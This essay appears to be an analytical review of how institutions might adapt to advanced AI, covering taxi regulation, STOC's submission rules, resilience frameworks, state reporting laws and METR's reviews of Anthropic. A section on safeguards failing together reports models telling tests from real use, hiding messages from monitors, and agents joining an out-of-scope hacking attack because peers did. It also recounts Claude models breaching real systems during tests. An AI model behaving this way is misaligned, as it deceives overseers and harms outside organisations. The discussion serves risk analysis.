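He gives taxis as a small example. Cities used to license them because a passenger had no other way to judge a stranger's car. Ride-hailing apps made it easy to find, track and rate drivers. In New York, the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing companies.

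Hammond also imagines cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. A society designed around visible light would suddenly be badly adapted. People could give up some privacy, rebuild their homes, or create a police force to inspect everyone's glasses. He thinks AI will force similar choices in many areas at once. In his scenario for the 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, regulators lose track of the economy, and tax revenue falls while companies take over one public service after another. He worries most that this could wreck the institutions people would need later, when AI becomes more dangerous.

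Hammond compares AI to the printing press, which he partly blames for the English Civil War. The press was two centuries old by then, although he argues that printed output only took off around the time of the war. If he is right about the cause, a technology can help bring down a government even after generations of warning, and a forecast of slow change is less reassuring.

The danger could also come from the state becoming too strong. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between tyranny and disorder to ask what would happen to free societies if AI could match people at every kind of decision. A government might use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule. In 2022, for example, the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly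 through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and police mostly let it pass, but software makes every instance visible.

The state could also fail in the opposite way, if people no longer need or obey it. Companies and private groups with powerful AI could hide their dealings from officials, or provide security and settle disputes better than the government does. The late Qing court had already become less needed and less obeyed as its governors raised their own troops and taxes.

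### Does AI damage the ability to adapt?

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that the strength of law, universities and the press is their ability to change while people continue to accept their authority. They think AI undermines this ability, which the optimists rely on. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a whole field, rather than one court or newspaper.

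An organisation can even change its purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects and premature birth after a vaccine had largely achieved its original goal. A change like that needs people who know the field, can argue about what the organisation is for, and have some loyalty to one another. Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to weaken all three. Staff who hand difficult tasks to a machine lose the skill to do them. Automating decisions removes chances for somebody to object. People who work mainly with software have fewer chances to build relationships with colleagues.

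In an abstract printed in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that some critics of AI measure it against courts and universities as they should work rather than as they do. Paul Horwitz's review in Jotwell gives one of Perlman's examples. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all, so a good lawyer is the wrong standard for judging the AI.

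Horwitz thinks this objection overlooks that an institution is more than the services it delivers. He also doubts that AI started institutions' problems, and compares it to "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". Trust in institutions had been falling for years, and leaders had grown used to giving in to pressure.

Data could help to answer Perlman's question. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, courts, newsrooms and universities that use AI heavily should lose skill and public trust faster than similar ones that use it little. Their argument gives good reasons to look for this effect, but it does not yet justify calling AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions, since organisations can change how they use AI when they notice the damage.

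### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human work. Even harsh governments have depended on labour, and could not neglect people's basic needs indefinitely without collapsing.

Advanced AI could weaken a state's financial reason to keep workers content. Suppose a state collects 100 in tax, 60 of it from wages. A general strike could cost it more than half its income, so it has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content. If AI then does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 5, a strike would cost the state very little. It would have a stronger reason to satisfy the owners of the AI systems, because taxes on their profits would supply most of its budget.

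Citizens could still vote in this state and pass laws to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because pressure in one area spreads to others. Companies that replace workers grow richer and can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't. Citizens could lose their position this way even if nobody planned it and no AI system rebelled.

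A treasury that replaces taxes on wages with taxes on AI profits has adapted, in the sense that it has found new resources and kept its functions. Historians could count this as a successful recovery even while citizens were losing their influence over the treasury, so the loss would not look like the fall of Rome or Barings.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in the account by Kulveit and colleagues makes the problem worse. He argues that real people who felt threatened would organise and fight back, and that politicians would notice them. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a severe social upheaval before the technology arrives, as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Resistance might therefore keep people in control and also be a second shock for institutions to survive.

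The two sides could test their disagreement by watching what happens when workers or voters try to limit the use of AI. If these attempts often succeed, and the limits last for years even though competitors ignore them, the evidence would favor Jedlička's view.

### How much do earlier technologies prove?

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists upheavals from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that societies eventually brought each of them under new rules and institutions. But particular institutions often fail even when others of their kind adapt. Horwitz mentions a strike by New York typesetters against new technology. The strike failed to stop the technology, and although journalism survived, it helped to close four newspapers, including the *New York Herald Tribune*.

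Kulveit and colleagues also argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people plenty of other work to move into. The record of surviving them is therefore weak evidence about how we would cope with a machine that could do nearly all mental work, including the new jobs it creates.

The usual reply is that people have said "this time is different" before and been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in 2021 described what AI would be like by 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he mostly got the direction of AI's effects on society wrong, as he has acknowledged. Many people also expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, but by 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign of this.

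This reply adds less than it seems to. If people raise the alarm about every major technology, their alarm about AI is not evidence that it is dangerous. But past false alarms only show that few technologies have been disastrous, which we already knew from the record of survival. Counting both would be counting the same evidence twice. Specific evidence about AI, such as how much human work it can replace, could change the estimate.

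One of the sceptics' predictions is also in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when the people worked in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that AI models forecast better than the median member of the public, and it projects from recent progress that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would end the human lead, but it would not refute the prediction, which only rules out AI doing meaningfully better than trained people.

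Narayanan and Kapoor believe that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. If they are right, everyone should be less confident, whether they predict collapse in detail, as Hammond does, or firmly expect institutions to cope.

### Size and novelty

Early measurements found larger effects on single tasks than on the whole economy. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants, in which AI raised their task completion rate by 12.2 per cent on average and the quality of their work by over 40 per cent. AI could make their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey which implied that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by less than one percentage point. This is roughly what they would expect, because helping with a task is only one step towards changing how an organisation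 works.

Such early figures are weak evidence of how large the shock could become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and checking the results, as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better than people at this work too. The shock may be comparable to industrialisation if people keep this work, but if they lose it, no earlier technology is a good guide to the shock's size.

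The novelty of advanced AI is easier to judge by asking which old remedies would still work. Recalling a dangerous product should work as well for software as for cars, as Tesla's recall shows. Retraining workers helps only if there is work that people can do better or more cheaply than AI. Strikes work only if employers need the strikers. A single score for AI's novelty therefore makes little sense, because the same technology could be familiar to a product safety regulator and quite new to a trade union.

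### Speed

AI has advanced very quickly. On a test of competition mathematics that Bullock and colleagues describe, AI scores rose from 6.9 per cent in 2021 to 84.3 per cent in 2023. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes AI speeding up its own development until it far surpasses people.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the rapid progress in capability because their claim is about use. When supporters of *AI 2027* ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each one has to learn for itself how to use AI. Hammond expects this obstacle to shrink. In his scenario, AI systems learn people's methods by watching them work and then take over, so companies no longer need a long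 project to install them. AI might also do part of the work of redesigning the organisations that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. It would still have to wait for legal permission, and for experiments on people or economies that take time regardless of the experimenter's intelligence.

The argument from slow adoption is weak more generally because AI can affect an institution that hasn't adopted it. The New York taxi commission lost most of its market to ride-hailing apps without adopting one itself. A court that avoids AI completely may still have to read claims that other people write with it. Slow adoption gives an institution time only if the people it deals with are slow too. Otherwise, its caution widens the gap between them.

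### A conference rewrites its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone through a small version of this. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026 the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 for the next one.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A technical paper on a hard problem used to be reasonable evidence that its author had spent months thinking about it. Such work was hard to fake, so the conference had less need to check this separately. Hammond's argument about costs fits this case well, because the old procedure relied on a difficulty that AI has greatly reduced.

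The committee responded with experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each one needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The video is meant to supply evidence that the authors understand their work, which a written paper no longer provides.

The rules alone have not made the load manageable. Suppose each paper needs three reviews and 400 people share the work. With 800 submissions, each person reads 6 papers, and with 1,665, each reads about 12 or 13. A limit of five papers per author doesn't reduce the load from many new authors submitting one paper each. Reviewers may be able to keep up if AI helps them check proofs, but they would still have to decide which results matter. An author could also learn to present an argument in a video without being able to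 answer questions about it.

STOC, a respected conference, noticed the problem, explained it openly and changed its rules in time for its next edition. This shows that an institution can respond quickly, though one conference can't show how others will respond. It's too early to say whether the adaptation succeeded, which will depend on whether the conference still selects good work that its authors understand. STOC also had advantages that most institutions lack, because a committee of experts could change the rules without passing a law and can try something else the following year if the experiment fails. A court that had to limit the number of claims per person would face much harder questions about people's rights.

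### Several shocks at once

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect different industries at different times, because each has its own rules and risks. If so, governments could deal with the effects one after another and learn as they went. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects on work, politics and culture to reinforce one another, so that a country with falling wages would also be less able to agree on a remedy.

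The evidence of 2026 leans slightly towards overlap. Some software companies were writing little of their code by hand, Horwitz described a public sphere already flooded with cheap or false AI content, and an academic conference was rewriting its rules. These changes are still far from several institutions failing together. A more serious danger is that institutions increasingly rely on the same products. Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by a handful of large companies. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that organisations that share a model may all make the same mistake, a common-cause failure. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different diagnostic system, and each system has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten hospitals are affected together is negligible, but it rises to 1 in 100 if they share one system.

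Narayanan and Kapoor agree about this danger, and cite the computer worms of the 2000s that spread because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. As a remedy, they want more companies and more openly available models, while critics who fear that a very powerful AI could escape control would rather have few developers and watch them closely.

### Damage to the means of recovery

In the historical cases, institutions that fell had usually lost some of what they needed for recovery. With AI, the most important thing to keep may be people who can do the work without it, or at least tell when it is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will stop investing in these skills as soon as they expect AI to replace them.

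Each of these decisions could be sensible for whoever makes it. A student who expects AI to write most software may do better in another field, and a company may save money by training fewer beginners. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI, some of that work will suit people with degrees in law, medicine or engineering. But these decisions are slow to reverse. Someone who decides against computer science in 2026 will not be a software engineer with ten years' experience in 2040, even if employers badly need one. Falling enrolment or fewer trainee posts could give early warning of a shortage, though hiring and fashion affect both.

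Public trust is harder to measure and probably just as important. Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to reduce it, while Horwitz thinks much of it was already gone. Either way, institutions would face the shock with less public goodwill than they had a generation ago, whereas the STOC committee could rely on a community that still wanted its conference to work.

### Who could help from outside?

In 1890 Barings could turn to other banks that were not in trouble themselves. A state that struggles with AI may find its neighbours struggling too, because the same systems are on sale everywhere. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the speech *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office. His call shows that a government sees the need for outside help, but it doesn't show that help would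 come.

The companies that build AI are the most obvious source of help, since they know the most about it. In Hammond's scenario, the American government hands one task after another to technology companies until it can do little without them. Those companies could help with many emergencies, but not reliably with one their own products had caused or one where their interests conflicted with the state's. Narayanan and Kapoor favor spreading knowledge and control more widely, so that a regulator could get advice from universities or rival companies. Whether it could do so in a crisis depends on how far those rivals are behind the leaders.

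### Could AI make institutions stronger?

Institutions can also use AI themselves. Bullock and colleagues describe how it could help regulators adjust rules as conditions change and help governments take account of comments from millions of citizens. A simple system on the social network X already does a little of this. Users can attach corrections to a post, and a correction counts for more when people on different sides of politics rate it as useful.

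AI can also do safety work that once took too much labor. Proving the security of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, at least where defenders can examine their own systems first.

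Better information is not enough. Bullock and colleagues mention a trial in which a tax department used a model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because nobody had set up a procedure for doing so. The department could not benefit until it changed its habits, which is the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

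A stronger institution may also be less accountable. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to take over much of officials' work, including tasks that require judgement. This could make a government cheaper, faster and much harder to bring down. But human officials sometimes protect a state by disobeying orders. In 1900, for example, the southern governors ignored the Qing court's order to fight, whereas AI officials that always obeyed would have carried it out.

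## How much can AI safety rest on institutional resilience?

The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend means measures such as backup power for hospitals, better fraud filters, vaccine stockpiles and rules for rerunning a corrupted election. Few of these change the AI systems themselves. Such measures work best against harms that people can repair, and they work only if they don't all fail together.

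### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Many AI safety measures act on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests or by restricting who may use it. The paper defines adaptation as acting on the last three steps, taking the capability and its spread as given.

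One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, messages designed to trick a particular person into giving away access. Suppose the target is an arms manufacturer. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal still steals weapon designs and sells them to a foreign state, the company can *remedy* part of the damage if it has stored false designs among the real ones. The government can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the buyer, since documents are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

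Even the remedy takes preparation, because the false designs have to be planted before the thief arrives. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle. People identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, which starts the cycle again. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this.

A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, points to road safety as a success. Deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But people had been dying on the roads for decades by then, which shows how much harm can occur before this method works. Smoking is a similar case, and Bernardi and colleagues note that acting on the danger took decades even after people widely understood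 it.

### One layer of defence, mostly untested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, treats resilience as one of several layers of defence, adding to companies' testing and technical safeguards without replacing them. It groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For example, a company can resist a cyberattack by requiring more than a password at login. It can absorb an attack by cutting off infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running. It can then recover by restoring its data from offline copies without paying a ransom, and help others adapt by reporting the attack.

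Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is not. There is little evidence on how well most of the measures would work against harm from AI, and the examples in their report come from emergencies that did not involve AI.

One institution's resilience can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail.

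Spending on resilience is small next to spending on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in seed grants, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, but the pledge doesn't show how much will go to resilience. Underinvestment is unsurprising because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and AI developers bear only part of the harm when things go wrong.

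### Measuring what a country could draw on

Governments could more easily decide where to spend if they knew where they were weak. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, would measure three things for each type of risk. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a state that collects little tax. *Coping capacity* is what a country can use straight after a shock, including emergency plans, medical stockpiles and specialists. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more security experts or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of the proposed measures are rough. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

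Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found several things to improve, including supplies for health emergencies and the cybersecurity of government bodies. But they did not give the country a score and could not say whether it was well prepared, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough and there were no comparable results from other countries. Much of the data was also out of date.

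The framework is promising because it covers tax revenue, skilled people and a working state, the kind of resources that failed institutions had often lost. It would be more useful if researchers repeated the assessment every few years, since a single one can't show whether a country is building up its reserves or using them up. Good marks for preparation can also mislead, as Credit Suisse's did.

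A bigger gap is that the framework does not yet cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop powerful AI systems. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found that researchers had not defined it well enough to measure a society's ability to handle it.

### Harms that allow a second attempt

Trial and error can work very well if people survive the errors. Suppose a society faces the same threat 20 times, and its defences fail 10 per cent of the time at first. If it can repair the damage and halve its chance of failure after each failure, it will suffer about 1.4 failures on average. If the first failure is beyond repair, the society has an 88 per cent chance of being ruined. The chance of at least one failure is the same in both cases, but the society can use what it learned only if the damage can be repaired.

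Many harms from AI would be repairable. A bank can refund a victim of fraud. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, so officials could do the same after large-scale manipulation with AI, though public trust might take longer to return. Other harms can't be undone. Nobody can bring back the people killed in an engineered pandemic. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

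Loss of control is the hardest case for Bernardi and colleagues' framework. They suggest that agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. That could work early on, while the agencies can still see what is happening and enforce their orders, but not after that. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that some risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even for a while. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its own models.

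The line between disasters that can be repaired and those that can't is not sharp, because smaller failures may come before an irreparable one. Drug companies test new medicines on a few volunteers before millions of people take them, and AI companies can similarly release a model in stages. People can then learn about an irreversible harm from mistakes they can still repair. This works only if they notice the small failures and the large one resembles them.

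### When safeguards fail together

Several imperfect safeguards can give excellent protection if they fail independently. If each of three fails 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent of cases. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a single event that defeats all of them. The chance of total failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%,

about fifty times as high. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness, so the usual improvements do very little.

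| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three, failing independently | 0.1% |
| Three, with a 5% chance of an event that defeats them all | 5.1% |
| The same, with each safeguard made twice as reliable | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth safeguard that the event also defeats | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth safeguard that the event does not affect | 0.5% |
| Three, with the chance of the common event cut to 1% | 1.1% |

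Advanced AI could be such an event for some sets of safeguards. Suppose a company relies on safety training, pre-release tests, and a second AI system that monitors the first. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research showing that monitoring is less reliable when AI agents know about it, and that agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary text. A model that can detect when it is being observed could therefore pass the tests, behave well in front of the monitor, and give its trainers a false idea of what it had learned.

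Using more AI systems does not necessarily help, because agents that copy one another are not independent checks. In a recent hacking incident that Großmann describes, OpenAI's agents recognised that an attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Human error can also remove several safeguards at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The same outside partner built all the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had also left off the cybersecurity safeguards that its released models carry, as is standard practice in such tests, so they were not there as a backup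 when the isolation failed.

Public institutions may share another kind of weakness. Like the STOC conference, many have relied on documents taking a lot of work to write, and Großmann warns that AI could overwhelm these institutions. A regulator, a court and a newspaper often catch one another's mistakes, but they could all struggle with the same flood of documents at once.

Physical safeguards would make it harder for AI to defeat every safeguard at once. A hospital generator, an offline copy of data and a stock of vaccines don't depend on an AI system being honest, or on an official telling a real document from a fake. They could be the fourth safeguard in the table, the one that the common event does not affect. They would limit the damage from many attacks, though not from a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, and a more capable system might find ways around them. The 5 per cent in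 the table is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real figure, which could rise as AI improves.

### Reporting deadlines and the pace of AI

American states have begun to require AI developers to provide the information needed for the first step of the adaptation cycle. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and also requires annual independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits do not begin until 1 January 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them.

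The audits will be narrow. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies follow their own published safety plans, so a company could pass while following a weak plan. The penalties are also light. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a developer's yearly revenue, and bad publicity may worry them more.

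Whether reporting within 72 hours is fast enough depends on the harm. Malicious software can spread widely in a few hours, so a report would come too late for the first victims but might protect others. A gradual loss of human skills may produce no single incident to report. Defences against both have to be in place beforehand, and reports mainly help people prepare for the next case.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' actions. That search missed some records, and the company found the fourth incident only in August 2026, although it had happened in January. Whether or not the new laws would cover such a case, it shows that noticing an incident can take much longer than reporting it. If a company takes 210 days to notice an incident, regulators hear of it after 213 days under a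 72-hour deadline and 225 days under a 15-day one, so faster detection would help much more than a stricter deadline.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. People could hardly have read that many records, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots.

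Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If task length keeps tripling every year, it will grow about fivefold in the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026 and the start of its audits, and it may well grow faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This makes the first step of the adaptation cycle harder at a time when it is becoming more urgent.

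### Why the present risk is low

The main reason to think that today's risk of catastrophe from AI is low is that models' abilities are limited, not that safeguards are good. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model behaves or pursues goals in ways its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, mainly because of these limits. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

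Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model attempts something catastrophic in a given year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an attempt succeeds. The yearly risk is then 1 in 100,000. If the model's successor is no more likely to try but succeeds 1 time in 10, the risk is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times as high, although nobody has removed a safeguard. The years without a catastrophe under the first model would be weak evidence of safety under the second, just as a sea wall's record against small floods is weak evidence that it would hold against a large one.

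The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for two November reports on using AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a plausible reason, but outsiders still have to take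 much of the assessment on trust.

Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards on this basis. Outside audits are therefore worth having, but for now they can more easily check whether a company kept its promises than whether its models are safe.

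### Resilience or prevention first?

The case for relying more on resilience starts from the falling cost of AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more people can build a model with a given capability, and governments will eventually be unable to supervise them all. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and thieves may steal private weights. Restrictions also make models less useful to people with legitimate needs, such as students and doctors with questions about dangerous viruses.

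Großmann thinks that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures people need now, since the solution may never come. People disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and their values change. No general method can guarantee that a complex system will behave as intended in every situation, and systems that each behave well can still do harm together. He accepts that his mathematical evidence concerns the worst case, so it may still be possible to verify simpler systems. The backups and vaccine stocks he recommends would be useful against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics even if alignment turned out to be easy.

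People who put prevention first reply that the ability to recover is worthless if the first failure is final. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a real possibility and wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. The argument has force even for people who would not go that far. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training to improve safety. In addition, UBS took over Credit Suisse when it failed, but there would be no larger institution to take over a society that lost control of AI.

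Großmann's own observation that even very rare failures add up at scale supports relying on prevention for the worst harms. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Insurers and courts could cope with a thousand mistaken refunds, but not with one irreversible catastrophe.

Both sides are right about different harms. Society can rely largely on resilience against fraud, election manipulation and most cyberattacks, because failures are repairable and restrictions would block many good uses. Resilience is a poor main defence against loss of control or an engineered pandemic, though it could still reduce the damage from a pandemic that prevention failed to stop. Prevention also requires strong institutions to inspect developers, enforce the limits and persuade other countries to do the same, and a government too weak to recover from a crisis may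 be unable to do this.

Prevention can also give society time to build resilience. Bernardi and colleagues think restricting the most advanced models at any given time may remain feasible even when older capabilities are widespread, and they recommend staged release so that society has longer to adapt. If costs keep falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $10 million in four years. Limits on the first version might give society about four years to prepare before many smaller groups could build their own. That is enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software, but making roads safer and reducing smoking took decades.
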